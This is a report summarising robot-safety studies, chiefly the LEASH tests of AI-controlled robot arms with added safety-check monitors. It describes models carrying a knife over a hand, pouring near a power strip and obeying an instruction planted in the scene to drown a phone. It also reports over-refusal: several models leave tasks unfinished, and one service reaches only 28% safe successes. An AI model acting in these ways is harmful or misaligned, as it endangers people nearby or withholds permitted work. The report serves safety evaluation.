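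Some dangers depend on what happened earlier. If a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and then folds the cloth, its camera may not show whether there is still paint inside. Stopping may also be unsafe, because a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put it down somewhere.

Tsai and colleagues also discuss 30 trials in which a four-legged robot used camera images to work out which areas to avoid. The remaining failures happened because the robot misinterpreted the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing robots on pairs of nearly identical scenes, for example with the lamp's cord caught around the pitcher's handle in only one of them. If the robot does exactly the same thing in both, it has not taken the cord into account.

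*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm. Some requests were harmful in themselves. Other tasks involved a hazard along the way, a sudden event, a malicious instruction placed in the scene, or a fact the model had to remember. It also counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

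When a hand entered the basket where the arm was supposed to put a knife, Google's Gemini 4 Argon kept moving the knife above it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed an instruction to put a phone into a bowl of water. A filter that only prevented collisions would have allowed the last two actions.

Zhu and colleagues then added three safety checks. A second AI model examined the camera images and judged the request, each proposed action, and each opening of the gripper or pouring movement. One general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, so they used faster models built for such decisions. On the real arm, each model attempted the 13 tasks once with the checks and once without:

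| Model | Harmful runs without checks | Harmful runs with checks | Safe successes with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Safe successes include justified refusals. The checks clearly helped, but the harm rate could still be as high as 21% after only 13 runs without harm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11% of runs without the checks and in none of 276 runs with them. If those 276 runs were independent, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 1%, but they were not, because they consisted of 92 tasks repeated three times each.

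Four of the models also avoided harm partly by leaving tasks unfinished. With the checks, they did not complete two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. A commercial robot-control service called the Dream API showed this pattern more strongly in simulation, with no harmful runs but only 28% safe successes.

The checks follow a written safety policy, so they may also miss dangers its writers did not foresee. The last check covers only pouring and opening the gripper, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not monitor other hazards during a long movement. The tests also cover only a list of tasks, so even a million harmless runs would put no upper limit on how often the robot causes accidents outside that list, such as catching a lamp cord and pulling a pitcher off a table.
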